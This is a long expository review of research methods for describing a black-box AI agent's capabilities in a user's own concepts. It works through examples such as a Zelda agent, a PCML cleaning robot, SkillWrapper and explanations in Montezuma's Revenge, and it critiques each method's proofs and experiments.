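| (start) | Link stands beside Ganon | Link at 6-3, Ganon at 5-3, Ganon alive, Link next to Ganon |
| S | Link turns to face down | no change |
| A | Link turns to face left | no change |
| E | Ganon disappears | Link at 6-3, cell 5-3 clear |
| A | Link moves left | Link at 5-3, cell 6-3 clear |

The abstraction function turns each of the five machine states, which are grids of coloured pixels, into a list of facts. The first three lists are identical, so the algorithm keeps only one of them. That leaves two changes between lists, and each becomes a candidate capability. The change that follows E will become "defeat Ganon".

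Comparing the lists from before and after shows the capability's effects. Cell 5-3 has become clear, so the capability makes that fact true. Three facts are no longer true (Ganon is at 5-3, Ganon is alive, Link is next to Ganon), so it makes those false. The recording also rules out some preconditions. Link won without the key, so having it cannot be a requirement.

So far the description covers one monster and two particular cells. To generalise it, the algorithm sorts the facts into a fixed order and replaces Link, Ganon and the cells with variables such as player1, monster1, cell1 and cell2, numbered by first appearance. If the agent defeats Ganon from above elsewhere on the grid, this produces the same pattern, and the algorithm merges the two descriptions.

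The user can also restrict the search to facts of interest, so that a step into an empty cell need not count as a separate capability. In the Zelda game, this left six capabilities: going next to Ganon, going next to the key, going next to the door, defeating Ganon, picking up the key and opening the door. The algorithm gives them only labels such as c4, and people supply the names.

### Settling the conditions

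A recording shows that Link defeated Ganon while the key lay in cell 9-4, but not whether the key's position mattered. An effect can also be missing from the recording, because a fact that was already true does not show up as a change. So the algorithm rechecks each fact, using the earlier method to find a test that distinguishes two versions of the description.

The agent has no instruction for c4, so the algorithm has to test c4 indirectly. It works out which facts should hold before and after c4, constructs machine states that match them, and checks whether the agent can get from one to the other. The agent tries, with whatever planning it normally uses, and the result is a yes or no. For a test with several capabilities in a row, the algorithm checks each step in turn and stops at the first failure.

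Verma and colleagues give an example using the fact "Ganon is alive". One version of the capability c4 requires Ganon to be alive, and another requires him not to be. In the test, Link starts beside a living Ganon, and the agent must reach the same state without Ganon. The agent succeeds, so the algorithm discards the second version.

The recording had already ruled that version out. It is harder to settle whether Ganon must be alive or whether it makes no difference. A test would have to start with a defeated Ganon still in its cell, but in this game a defeated Ganon disappears. If no test can separate two descriptions, they make the same predictions, and the earlier method keeps both. Including the condition that Ganon is alive doesn't make the finished description less accurate, but it gives the player little information, since any Ganon on the grid is alive.

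The finished description of c4 roughly means that if the player is in cell 1, next to a living monster in cell 2, then the player can reach a state in which cell 2 is empty, the monster is defeated and no longer there, and the player is not next to it. The effects don't include a change to the player's position, so the player is still in cell 1.

The condition that Link must be next to Ganon is puzzling, given how the tests work. Suppose Link starts five cells away, and the question is whether the agent can reach a state in which Link is in his starting cell and Ganon is gone. An agent that searches for routes could walk to Ganon, defeat it and walk back, so the answer would be yes and the condition would seem unnecessary. The published description nevertheless includes it, and Verma and colleagues do not explain how the algorithm excludes such detours.

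The conditions in c4 are therefore sufficient for success, but they don't define the whole capability boundary. To find out whether Link can defeat a distant Ganon, the player must combine c4 with the capability of going next to Ganon.

### What the proofs promise

Verma and colleagues prove that the descriptions are consistent with the recordings, meaning that each recorded change has a capability on the list that reproduces it. This property is weak on its own, since a plain list of the recorded changes would also have it. They also prove that the descriptions are as specific as the evidence allows. Adding any further condition or effect would contradict something an agent with the same recorded behaviour might do.

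The most useful guarantee for a user is **realizability**. A capability is realizable if, whenever its preconditions hold, the agent can achieve its effects through some series of actions. This must be true in every machine state that fits the preconditions, including states that differ in ways the user has no words for.

According to the last theorem, which is about completeness, the algorithm will eventually find every capability that the vocabulary can express, given enough recordings of random behaviour in which every possible change has some chance of appearing. The experiments were far from that limit, because each recording came from the solution to one randomly generated game. The agent may therefore have capabilities that are missing from the finished list.

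The method depends on assumptions about the agent and its world. *User-Driven Capability Assessment of Taskable AI Systems* (Srivastava and Verma, 2025), a tutorial on the method, lists several, including that actions always have the same results, that the relevant state is fully observable, and that the agent does not change. The Zelda game satisfies the first two, and the test agents satisfied the third.

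A household robot would violate all three assumptions. If pressing E failed one time in ten, a single failure could make the algorithm permanently discard a correct description. If some monsters wore armour that did not appear on the screen, Link would win in one game and lose in another that looked identical, and no question about visible states could explain why. Verma (2024) lists later versions of the method for agents whose results vary by chance and for agents that change, in *Data Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Black-Box Taskable AI Systems*.

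The version for changing agents starts from the old description and looks for signs that it is out of date. In one example from Srivastava and Verma, a robot that used to drive straight from the laboratory to the warehouse now goes by way of the factory. If the robot normally takes the shortest route, it has probably lost the ability to drive there directly. The questions then cover only the parts of the description that may have changed. Updating the description took 61 questions on average on a test problem called Rovers when half of it had changed, compared with 316 for starting again.

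### Which way Link is facing

The theorems also depend on how the user's concepts group the machine's states. Verma and colleagues assume **local connectivity**, which means that if two machine states produce the same list of user concepts, the agent's actions can lead from either one to the other. For example, if two states differ only in the direction Link faces, and the user's concepts don't include direction, the agent must be able to get from either state to the other.

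When Link is next to Ganon, he can be facing any of four directions. Each direction is a separate machine state, but all four states have the same list of facts. Pressing E works only when Link is facing Ganon. In the other three states, he can turn to face Ganon with one key press and then press E, so the description is true in all four. Leaving out the direction hides only the extra key press, which does no harm unless the player is counting key presses.

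The same reasoning covers any result. If one state in a group can lead to the result, and every other state in the group can lead to that state, then every state in the group can lead to the result. So among states that the user cannot tell apart, either all can lead to the result or none can, as required for a capability boundary to be expressible.

Verma and colleagues make expressibility a separate assumption because each description must also take a particular form, a single list of conditions joined by "and". If Link could open a door with either a key or a crowbar, the player's concepts might be adequate, but the algorithm would need two capability descriptions, one for each tool.

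A small change to the rules would make the omission serious. Suppose Link, once next to Ganon, had only one key press to defeat it before it killed him. He would win by pressing E if he was already facing Ganon, but would die if he had to turn first. The seven concepts would still produce the same list of facts for all four directions. If all four were equally common, "Link can defeat Ganon when he is next to it" would be wrong three times out of four. The best yes-or-no answer in this vocabulary would be that he can't, which would still be wrong one time in four.

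The algorithm has no step that looks for missing concepts, so it might not detect this problem. Each test starts from an actual machine state, and Srivastava and Verma include among the inputs a procedure that picks a state to match a list of user concepts. If that procedure always placed Link facing Ganon, every test would succeed, and nothing in the answers would suggest that the resulting description was wrong. Adding the concept "facing Ganon" would fix this, and every player presumably has that concept already.

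Even in the original game, realizability by definition requires only that a winning series of key presses exists, not that the agent will find it. This makes no difference for an agent that searches every route. But an agent that has learned to press E as soon as it is beside Ganon, without turning first, would fail from three directions out of four, although a winning series exists in every case. A description that satisfied the definition could still mislead someone who relied on it, because the agent's learned behaviour can achieve less than the game allows.

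The experiments included both agents that searched for routes and agents that followed policies, which were fixed rules the researchers had written by hand. Both kinds played the Zelda game and three others, about cooking pasta, building a snowman, and pushing blocks into holes to reach cheese. The agents with fixed rules needed more questions in almost every case, because many tests required them to pass through states that their rules did not lead to.

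The number of questions grew with the size of the grid for all of them. Verma and colleagues measured the number of questions and the time each took, but not how often the finished descriptions correctly predicted an agent's behaviour in new games. They rely on proofs for that, so their claim that the descriptions match the agent's behaviour depends on whether the proofs' assumptions hold.

### Whether people can use the descriptions

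To test whether the descriptions help people, Verma and colleagues recruited 108 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and randomly split them into two groups of 54. Everyone read the rules of the Zelda game. One group then read English descriptions of the five keys, and the other read English descriptions of the six capabilities. For each description, participants chose the phrase that best summarized it.

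Both groups then answered the same five questions. For each one, they saw a picture of the game at the start and another at the end, and chose which of five sequences would take Link from one to the other. The keys group saw sequences of key presses, and the capability group saw sequences of capabilities.

The analysis covers 41 people from the keys group and 43 from the capability group. The capability group answered faster on all five questions, and each difference in time was statistically significant (p < 0.05). They also got more answers right, but the researchers report a significance test only for the times.

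Verma and colleagues write that they discarded 23 responses, but 108 minus 84 is 24, with 13 people missing from the keys group and 11 from the capability group. One response is very unlikely to have changed the result. The exclusion rate is more troubling, since about a fifth of the participants were screened out by a question whose text contained the answer. Those who remained were presumably more careful than the average recruit.

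The difference in answer options matters more. One option in the keys group was a string of 13 key presses. To check it, a participant had to follow Link around the grid and track which way he was facing, because pressing D twice after moving up turns him and then moves him only one cell. The whole game takes only six capabilities, and none of them requires tracking direction, so it is unsurprising that the capability group was faster. The result shows that people reason more easily about large steps than small ones, but it can't show how much the quality of the algorithm's descriptions contributed.

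The summary phrases make this even harder to judge. The researchers wrote the phrases and told participants that later questions would refer to each capability by the phrase they picked. Someone who picked "defeat Ganon" for c4 could answer from that phrase and the rules of the game, without thinking about the preconditions and effects again. A comparison with descriptions that contained a wrong precondition would have shown whether participants used the details at all.

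The phrases people chose suggest that the descriptions were generally easy to recognise, at least with eight phrases to choose from. All 43 people in the capability group chose the right phrase for four of the six capabilities. About 9 per cent mistook "go next to door" for "go next to wall", and 16 per cent mistook "pick key" for "break key". Picking or breaking the key would remove it from its cell, which may be why some people confused the two.

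Everyone in the capability group received the same vocabulary, and nobody checked beforehand which concepts each person had. Verma and colleagues suggest that people who work together, for example in a factory, may already share a vocabulary. Their study relied on ordinary English words, which seems reasonable for a game with a monster, a key and a door.

Verma describes the wider project as personalized assessment, but the study doesn't test whether personalizing the descriptions helps. To test this, researchers could find players who sort the game's situations differently, generate descriptions from each player's concepts, and give some players descriptions made for someone else. If those players predicted the agent's behaviour just as well as the others, there would be little reason to fit the vocabulary to the individual.

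## Testing language-model and robot agents for what they can do

The algorithm that Verma and colleagues applied to the Zelda agent suits only agents whose actions always have the same results. But a robot sometimes drops what it is holding, and a language model that steers a robot may choose a different move each time it reads the same prompt. Descriptions of such systems therefore need to include probabilities, and estimating those requires repeated trials.

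*Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) presents QACE, a method that adds both. In the paper's example, a cafe robot can try to pick up an item if it is where the item is and has a free arm and some battery charge. It then ends up holding the item with probability 0.7, runs out of charge with probability 0.2, and otherwise changes nothing. QACE compares pairs of candidate descriptions, much as the Zelda algorithm does, but it runs each test several times and estimates the probabilities by counting outcomes. In tests on four agents, QACE needed at most 4 per cent as many samples as a rival method to reach the accuracy at which the rival stopped improving.

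QACE must be given the names of the agent's capabilities, though, and it describes each capability with a single list of conditions joined by "and". The agents in its experiments were planning programs, which are more orderly than language models. *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called Probabilistic Capability Model Learning (PCML) that removes the first two restrictions. The paper also includes agents that run on language models.

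### Rules with several outcomes

PCML describes each capability by its **intent**, the fact or facts the agent is trying to bring about, stated in the user's concepts (such as "the kitchen is clean"). Each capability also has a set of rules, and each rule pairs a condition on the starting state with the possible outcomes and their probabilities. One capability may need several rules because the starting state affects what else happens. For example, a robot that starts in another room has to travel first and may change things on the way.

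Bramblett and colleagues illustrate this with a cleaning robot. One of its rules for cleaning a room applies when the robot has the vacuum and is either charged or at the charger.

| Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | The room is clean and the battery is no longer charged |
| 0.25 | The room is clean and the robot is at the charger |
| 0.25 | The battery is no longer charged and the room is still dirty |

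The room ends up clean three times in four. A yes-or-no description would have to be "yes", which would be wrong a quarter of the time by the least-error formula. It would also omit the battery's state, which matters to anyone who wants a second room cleaned, because the rule applies again only if the robot is charged or at the charger.

PCML finds candidate intents from changes in the list of user concepts, much as the Zelda algorithm found capabilities, but it starts with random moves in a simulator. If the kitchen becomes clean, for example, PCML adds a clean kitchen as a candidate intent, along with the same result for other rooms. The experiments used only single-fact intents. Bramblett and colleagues expect that a later version could ask users which results matter to them, so that a description could fit their purposes as well as their concepts.

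### Looking for a disagreement

PCML then gives the agent an intent, lets it try, and records which facts were true before and after. It groups the starting states that have produced the same set of outcomes and writes one rule for each group. This does not determine what to predict for untested starting states.

PCML keeps two models that treat those states in opposite ways. The **pessimistic model** applies a rule only to states in which PCML has tested the agent. The **optimistic model** applies it to every state except those that have shown a different set of outcomes. Suppose the cleaning robot has succeeded with the vacuum and a charged battery and failed without the vacuum, but PCML hasn't tested it with the vacuum and a flat battery at the charger. The pessimistic model has no rule for that case, while the optimistic model includes success as a possible outcome. If the robot cleans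 the room when tested, PCML has to expand the pessimistic model to cover the case. If the robot always fails, PCML has to remove the possibility of success from the optimistic model.

Reaching a useful test can take several steps, such as sending the robot to the charger and running its battery down. PCML plans these steps with Monte Carlo tree search, a method better known from programs that play Go. It simulates many sequences of capabilities and spends more simulations on the promising ones. At each state it picks the capability with the highest value of

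V + κ√(ln N / n),

where V is the current estimate of how well the capability leads to disagreements, N is the number of visits to the state, n is the number of times the search has tried the capability there, and κ is a constant (√2 in the experiments). Suppose that after 100 visits the search has tried one capability 80 times, with V = 0.30, and another 20 times, with V = 0.10. The scores are about 0.64 and 0.78, so the search tries the neglected one next.

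Bramblett and colleagues built two versions. PCML-E tracks every probability the two models predict and looks for the plan that makes their predictions differ most. PCML-S samples individual states and favours plans that lead to a state only one model allows, because if the agent reaches that state, the other model must be wrong.

The agent carries out each plan 25 times. PCML adds the results to its records, rebuilds both models and searches again, until time runs out or 20 plans in a row produce nothing new. It then returns the pessimistic model, which is the safer of the two for untested situations.

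### What the proofs cover

Bramblett and colleagues call a model sound with respect to the recorded data if everything it predicts is in the data, and complete if it predicts everything in the data. In the main text, they state as their first theorem that the optimistic model is sound and the pessimistic model is both sound and complete. In the appendix, however, they prove that the optimistic model is complete, but not that it is sound.

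The appendix must be right, because the optimistic model is meant to make predictions about untested states. An earlier passage in the main text also describes both models as complete, so "sound" in the theorem is presumably a slip. Someone who relies on the theorem alone could mistake the optimistic model's predictions about untested states for things the agent has done, when they are only things that no test has ruled out.

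The remaining theorems concern the agent's true behaviour and all assume that the user's concepts can express it. This assumption is stronger when outcomes are probabilistic, because two machine states with the same list of concepts must give the same chance of every outcome. If it holds, a finite set of further observations would make the two models agree. Once every possible outcome has appeared in the data, models that agree are also correct.

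That last condition is easy to overlook, and the final theorem does not state it. If the cleaning robot has a 1 per cent chance of breaking a vase on each attempt, the chance of seeing no accident in 25 attempts is 0.99²⁵, or about 78 per cent. With no accident observed, both models would omit it and match each other perfectly.

The proof that the probabilities become accurate with enough data also seems to have a gap. It counts outcomes separately for each starting state, but Bramblett and colleagues define the rules so that they pool all states with the same set of possible outcomes. Suppose cleaning succeeds nine times in ten on tiles and one time in ten on carpet. Success and failure are possible on both floors, so the two would share a rule, which would give a 50 per cent chance of success if both were tested equally often. More testing would not correct this, even for a user who has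 words for tiles and carpet.

### An agent that does better from further away

In the experiments, GPT-4.1-mini controlled an agent in MiniGrid, a small maze with locked doors, a key and lava. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct controlled SayCan, a simulated robot that moves blocks on a table. A third small model, Phi-4-multimodal-instruct, stacked blocks from pictures. Stronger models already existed when the work appeared in December 2025, so the success rates below show whether PCML can describe an unreliable agent, not what current AI can do. The last row comes from LAO*, a conventional planning program.

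| Agent | Task | What PCML found |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | Go to the north-west quadrant | Succeeds 10% of the time; also picks up a key and opens a door unnecessarily |
| MiniGrid | Fetch the blue key from the south-west | Succeeds 80% of the time from the north-west; fails when it starts near the key |
| SayCan | Put the green block on the yellow one | Succeeds about 6% of the time; lifts the whole tower 40% of the time; often knocks down or unstacks blocks |
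| LAO* | Place block A | Always uses block C if its top is clear, and otherwise block B |

The MiniGrid agent has more trouble with the key when it starts nearby, which is useful to know because few people would guess it. A user can also multiply the success rates to estimate how often two steps will work in sequence. Sending the agent to the north-west and then for the key should work about 8 times in 100 (0.10 × 0.80), provided the second step doesn't depend on how the agent arrived.

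The 10 per cent is harder to interpret. The vocabulary in this experiment records only which quadrants the agent and the key are in, so it doesn't distinguish a cell next to lava from other cells in the same quadrant. The agent might succeed one time in ten from every cell, or reliably from a few cells and never from the others. In the second case, a user with finer concepts could choose a good starting cell. SayCan's 6 per cent is also hard to interpret. Bramblett and colleagues report that its vision system often mistakes the yellow block for the green one when the two are close together. Unless the vocabulary includes closeness, the figure averages over easy and hard arrangements.

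The result for block A probably reflects a preference, since it comes from how the planner breaks ties. PCML records what an agent does when it pursues an intent, so an agent that never places A on B while C is free looks the same as one that cannot do so. Bramblett and colleagues regard telling the two apart as an open problem.

To measure accuracy, they compared each model's predictions with the agent's behaviour in new trials. If a model gives an outcome a probability of 0.75 and it happens 60 per cent of the time, the error is 0.15, and the final score is the average of these errors. The baseline used the same learning procedure with randomly chosen tests. PCML's error was about 60 per cent lower than the baseline's on MiniGrid and on Overcooked, a cooking game, but only 20 per cent lower on SayCan. Choosing tests carefully helps less when the agent rarely reaches the situation being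 tested. On one block-stacking problem, random testing eventually matched PCML's accuracy, but it needed 19 times as many attempts.

These scores only partly measure how well PCML finds a capability boundary. Before the comparison, the researchers removed the rules under which an agent fails to achieve its intent, to focus on what it can achieve. The scores therefore provide little evidence about how well the models predict outright failure.

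### Rules that do not carry over

In an earlier version, Bramblett and colleagues tried to generalise the descriptions over objects and places. For example, a general rule might be that the agent can fetch the key from any quadrant next to the key's own, whereas a specific rule would name the north-west quadrant. The general rules predicted badly because the MiniGrid agent could pick up the key from some quadrants but not others, even though the quadrants were connected in the same way and the vocabulary gave no other reason to treat them differently.

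The final descriptions use the names of the quadrants because no other available concepts marked the difference. This makes the descriptions more faithful but less useful elsewhere. A person who learns that this agent does well from the north-west learns nothing about how it would do in another maze. The cafe robot's rules, however, cover any item and any location, and QACE's rules stayed accurate in tests with more objects than it had trained on. Those agents' abilities followed general rules, which may not be true of a language model's abilities.

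Specific rules can also become very long. The pessimistic model's condition is a list of complete states joined by "or". Suppose the cleaning robot's vocabulary also records whether each of four other rooms is clean. The short condition about the vacuum and the charger then covers 48 complete states (three combinations of battery and location times 16 combinations of clean and dirty rooms). PCML stores its conditions in a compact form, but if only 30 of the 48 states have been observed, the exact condition could still contain many exceptions about rooms that make no difference to the robot.

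It is unknown whether people could use such descriptions, because Bramblett and colleagues did not test them on users. They also supplied the concepts themselves and treated finding good ones as a separate problem.

### After an update

A description can go out of date when a company changes the agent. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) presents the method for updating descriptions that produced the earlier Rovers result. Its example is a rover that can collect a rock sample if its battery is at least half charged. After an update, the rover needs a full battery, and mission planners who don't know about the change will struggle to collect enough samples.

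Ordinary observation can reveal new abilities, because the agent does something the old description rules out. Lost abilities are harder to notice. For example, the updated rover can take samples only on a full battery, so every success in its log would still fit the old rule that half a charge is enough.

The method therefore looks for detours, like the trip by way of the factory in Srivastava and Verma's example. If a half-charged rover now recharges before it takes a sample, its plan is longer than the shortest one under the old description. The algorithm marks the first action in the old plan where the two plans differ, then asks the agent questions to relearn that action's preconditions and effects.

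When half of a description had changed, this took an average of 11.4 questions on a block-stacking problem, compared with 40 for starting again. But the method rechecks only the parts of the old description that an observation has cast doubt on, so some errors survive. When the researchers changed every part, the updated descriptions were at least 50 per cent accurate on all six test problems, whereas starting again gave completely accurate ones. Replacing the language model inside an agent may be closer to changing every part than to the rover's new battery rule.

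Detours are also poor evidence about an agent like the one in MiniGrid, which opens doors for no reason even when nothing has changed. Nayyar and colleagues assume that the same vocabulary works before and after the update. The rover's vocabulary happens to include both "half charged" and "fully charged". If the new software instead required a warm battery, someone would have to add a concept for that before the vocabulary could express the change.

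### Concepts that a robot's failures call for

*SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that adds missing concepts automatically. It starts with no concepts, only a set of skills the robot can carry out, such as picking up, pouring and wiping. A foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model, GPT-5 in these experiments) suggests sequences of skills. The robot tries them while a camera takes pictures before and after each skill.

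SkillWrapper looks for a new concept when its current description predicts success for two attempts at a skill but only one succeeded. GPT-5 then compares the two attempts and proposes a concept that distinguishes them. For example, one robot arm could put objects on clean plates but not on dirty ones. Concepts about what the gripper is holding do not distinguish these cases. The finished vocabulary includes "plate is dirty", defined by visible traces of food. GPT-5 also labels each concept as true or false from the pictures. SkillWrapper keeps a proposed concept only if it helps explain enough of the attempts so far. A similar check looks for successful and failed attempts that seem to have had the same effects.

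Yang and colleagues used the resulting descriptions to plan 20 easy, 20 hard and 10 impossible tasks in a simulated kitchen. The figures are the percentages of easy and hard tasks solved, and of impossible tasks correctly recognised as impossible.

| Where the concepts came from | Easy | Hard | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human expert, who also wrote the rules | 81 | 58 | 100 |
| The simulator's built-in list | 79 | 22 | 42 |
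| SkillWrapper | 74 | 40 | 100 |
| GPT-5, from all the pictures at once | 23 | 2 | 63 |

The simulator's own list of concepts did badly on hard tasks, even though its designers meant it to identify every possible state. It had no concept for an object with nothing on top of it, and the robot can only pick up such objects. A person could describe one by saying that nothing is on it, but the rules' format didn't allow "nothing". So a vocabulary can distinguish every state and still be inadequate for rules of a particular form.

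Having too many concepts also hurt the results. Without the search for contrasting attempts, GPT-5 kept proposing new concepts, and the rules filled up with unnecessary conditions. Even with the full SkillWrapper method, one extra concept, "on cutting board", hurt results by splitting the records into groups too small to learn from. An extra concept can raise the error of rules learned from limited data, even though it never raises the lowest possible error.

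### Whose word is "full"?

The robot's failures determine which distinctions SkillWrapper needs, and GPT-5 chooses the words for them and decides when they apply. The user contributes nothing to this vocabulary, although in an earlier paper, also called *SkillWrapper*, Yang, Raman and colleagues wanted everyday users to be able to interpret the conditions and effects of a robot's skills. The experiments measure how well the robot plans, not whether a person would understand the descriptions.

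The concepts have ordinary English names, but people may use them differently. GPT-5 defined "mug full" as having contents that reach the rim. The human expert's corresponding concept, "container filled", applies when there is anything inside. Both sets of rules allow the robot to pour only if the concept is false, so GPT-5's rule allows pouring into a half-full mug and the expert's forbids it. A user may also call a mug full when it still has room for milk, which matches neither definition.

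*Continual learning and refinement of causal models through dynamic predicate invention* (2026) presents a system that gives its concepts labels such as p₂. In a game about crossing lava, the system used p₂ in its rules for both movement and death, and the researchers showed how such labels line up with human concepts. A label like p₂ is useless to a newcomer, but nobody will assume they already understand it.

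On the real robot arm, plans based on GPT-5's concepts solved 77 per cent of the problems in the training environments, and plans based on the expert's solved 67 per cent. There were only five problems and three runs, so the difference could be chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that foundation models may be better at recognising concepts they made up themselves. If so, replacing GPT-5's definition of a full mug with the user's own could make the description easier to follow but the robot less reliable.

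An AI system can misjudge a familiar concept even when everyone agrees on its meaning. GPT-5 judged four of the arm's six concepts correctly in every picture, but it was right about "gripper empty" and "holding" only 60 per cent of the time, possibly because a sponge was too close in colour to the background. Errors on these two concepts caused all of the arm's planning failures. A user who read that the gripper must be empty would apply the rule correctly by looking at the gripper, while the robot's planner relied on GPT-5's wrong answer.

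Yang and colleagues had to check these judgements by hand because GPT-5 had just invented the concepts and no answer key existed. Averaged over all the concepts, they counted 86.7 per cent of the judgements as correct for the arm and 98.5 per cent for a second, two-armed robot. Those figures depend on how the researchers read each definition. A user could check a few dozen pictures the same way, and their disagreements with GPT-5 would show which concepts they did not share with it.

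## Explaining a failed plan in concepts the user supplied

Sreedharan and colleagues started from a list of concepts and explained an agent's behaviour using only those, whereas SkillWrapper gets its concepts from GPT-5. For some of their tests, the list came from players. Their method is narrower in scope than a full capability description. A user who has seen the agent's plan suggests a different one, and the system explains why the agent did not follow it.

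The main example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game from 1984. An explorer has to climb down to the lowest platform, jump over a skull and go on to a key, a plan with a total cost of 20. A user might ask why the explorer doesn't just walk left at the skull, or attack it (a move the researchers added for the example). The researchers call such an alternative a **foil**.

The system runs the foil in a simulator. Walking left into the skull fails, so the system explains that "move left" has an unmet precondition, that there is no skull on the left. Attacking works but has a high cost, so the system explains that attacking while there is a skull on the left costs at least 500. If the foil is as good as the agent's own plan, the agent can switch to it.

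The system could also replay the foil and let the user watch it fail, but Sreedharan and colleagues point out that the user may still not recognise what in the scene caused the failure.

### Teaching the system to recognise a concept

The simulator stores each moment of the game as an image or as the contents of the console's memory, so the system needs a classifier for every concept on the list. Each classifier is trained on examples of states with the concept and states without it. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, the researchers used about 600 positive examples of each concept and twice as many negative ones. They trained on 70 per cent of the examples and tested on the rest, where the classifiers' average accuracy was 99.7 per cent. The researchers wrote these concepts themselves, ten for each of two screens.

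Users supplied the concepts for a second game, Sokoban, in which the player pushes a box to a target. The researchers made two variants, one with a switch on the floor that affects pushing and one with pink cells from which a push carries a penalty of 10 instead of 1. Graduate students who did not know the research played a variant in a web browser and then described the concepts they thought mattered for particular actions. Six people supplied 25 different concepts for the switch game, and seven supplied 38 for the pink-cell game.

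That is only four or five different concepts per person, so the system used a pooled list that was no single person's vocabulary. The researchers merged descriptions that seemed to mean the same thing and dropped two concepts from each game because they could not make sense of them, though the players who wrote them may have found them perfectly clear. This left 18 concepts for one game and 32 for the other.

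The players did not label any examples either. The researchers wrote a script for each concept to pick out the matching states. Suppose a player wrote "box near a wall" and meant a box touching the wall, while the script also accepted a gap of one cell. The classifier could then pass its test and still label some states differently than the player would.

The Sokoban classifiers were right more than 99 per cent of the time, but high accuracy is easier to reach when a concept is rare. The researchers treated every state without a given concept as a negative example. If a concept appears in one state out of a hundred, a classifier that always answers "absent" is right 99 per cent of the time.

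### Striking out candidates

A precondition must hold every time the action works. To explain a failure, the system lists the concepts that were absent when the action failed, since any of them might be the missing precondition. It then takes short random walks from states in the plan or the foil, looking for states in which the same action works. If a concept is absent from one of those states, it is not a precondition, and the system removes it from the list.

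In this invented run, the explorer is on the lowest platform without the key, has a skull immediately to the left, and cannot walk that way. Four of the user's concepts are absent from that state.

| State in which walking left works | No skull on the left | Skull on the right | On the top platform | Holding the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top platform, no skull nearby, no key | stays | struck out | stays | struck out |
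| Lowest platform, skull far away, no key | stays | – | struck out | – |

Only "no skull on the left" survives, so the system offers it as the explanation.

Now suppose the user never mentioned skulls. The only candidates are then the top platform and the key, and the same two states rule out both. The system concludes from the empty list that its vocabulary is insufficient. The second working state and the failing state have the same list of concepts (lowest platform, no key), so the vocabulary cannot express the boundary between working and failing states.

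An empty list does not always mean that. For the door that opens with either a key or a crowbar, the search would strike out both concepts. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore treat combinations such as "key or crowbar" as additional concepts, which the computer can build without asking the user for anything.

Stopping too early causes the opposite mistake. Without the skull concepts, "on the top platform" would have been the only candidate left after the first working state, and the system would have given a wrong explanation instead of detecting that its vocabulary lacked a concept. Kambhampati and colleagues warn of a similar error when a system interprets a person's demonstration or other wordless advice. The system may choose a hypothesis that uses concepts it already has when it needs a new one.

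The random walks stay near the plan and the foil, so even a correct explanation may not hold elsewhere in the game. The system also names only one missing precondition, because studies of human explanation suggest that people want a selective answer. If two were missing, a user who fixed the first would fail again.

### When the foil works but costs more

When a foil succeeds but costs more than the agent's plan, the system looks for statements of the form "this action costs at least this much when these concepts are true". It estimates each minimum cost by sampling states in which the concepts are true and taking the action's lowest cost among them. It tries single concepts first, then pairs, and so on, until the minimum costs along the foil add up to more than the cost of the agent's plan.

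In the switch version of Sokoban, for example, a push costs 10 with the switch off and 1 with it on, and every other action costs 1. Suppose the agent's plan visits the switch and takes 12 steps, for a cost of 12. The user's foil skips the switch and needs only 8 steps, three of them pushes. "Wall on the left" is true during those pushes, but a push beside a wall can cost as little as 1, so this concept shows only that the foil costs at least 8. With "switch off", each push costs at least 10, so the foil costs at least 35, which explains why the agent chose the plan that costs 12.

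The system can safely say "at least" only if it has sampled enough. The lowest cost it observes can't be below the true minimum, but it can be above it if the sampling missed a lower-cost case.

### How sure the system can be

A concept that is true almost everywhere will survive the elimination whether or not it matters. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore calculate an **explanatory confidence**, the probability that a given candidate really is a precondition. Let q be that probability so far, and let p be the share of all sampled states in which the concept is true. If the concept is a precondition, it must be true in any state where the action works. If it is not, they assume it is true there as often as anywhere else, with probability p. By Bayes' rule, each working state in which the concept is true changes the confidence to

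q′ = q / (q + p(1 − q)).

Suppose the confidence q starts at 0.5. If a concept is true in one state out of five, one working state raises q to 0.83, and a second raises it to 0.96. If a concept is true in 99.95 per cent of states, 88 working states raise q only to 0.511.

The lowest confidence in the *Montezuma's Revenge* experiments was in fact 0.511. The missing precondition was apparently that the explorer must not be on the rope, which is true nearly all the time. The system still gave the right answer, because about 100 samples had eliminated every other candidate. (The paper's appendix gives an average of 0.504 for the three foils on that screen, which is impossible if 0.511 was the lowest of them.)

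The formula considers each concept separately, so its confidence in one doesn't rise when the others are eliminated. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, note that if the list of concepts is known to be complete, the search can stop when one candidate remains, since one of the listed concepts must have been missing. The doubt reflected in the 0.511 is therefore mostly about whether the real condition is on the list at all. This makes it hard to choose a minimum confidence for showing an explanation. A minimum of 0.6 would have suppressed this correct one, but 0.5 would let through concepts with almost no evidence behind them. The researchers suggest setting the minimum according to how much harm a wrong explanation would do.

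Classifier errors are another source of doubt. In some early runs, a classifier missed a concept that was present, so the search eliminated the true precondition and ended with an empty list. A user would then have had to supply a concept that was already in the vocabulary. In the final version, an apparent absence only lowers the confidence in a concept, and the system drops the concept when its confidence falls below 0.01. For example, if a concept is true in one state out of five, its confidence is 0.9, and its classifier errs one time in a hundred, one apparent absence lowers the confidence to about 0.10 and a second eliminates the concept.

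Sreedharan and colleagues also worried that explanations built from a user's own concepts could easily encourage confirmation bias. People list the concepts they already believe are important, and they may readily accept an answer that fits those beliefs. The confidence measure is meant to guard against this, but it can fail when the user's concept tends to occur with the real cause.

In the garage with 100 boxes, for example, someone who sorts boxes by size asks why the robot won't lift a big one, and the system samples ten boxes that the robot can lift. Of the 64 boxes it can lift, 54 are small, so all ten will be small about one time in six. When that happens, because 60 per cent of all boxes are small, the formula gives "the box must be small" a confidence of 0.994, even though the real condition is weight.

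The formula goes wrong here because small boxes are more common among the boxes the robot can lift (84 per cent) than in the whole garage. The researchers checked the corresponding assumption in the switch game, where no irrelevant concept's frequency differed by more than 0.018. More samples from the garage would eventually include a big, light box, which would rule out "small". But a user who expected size to matter has little reason to ask for more samples.

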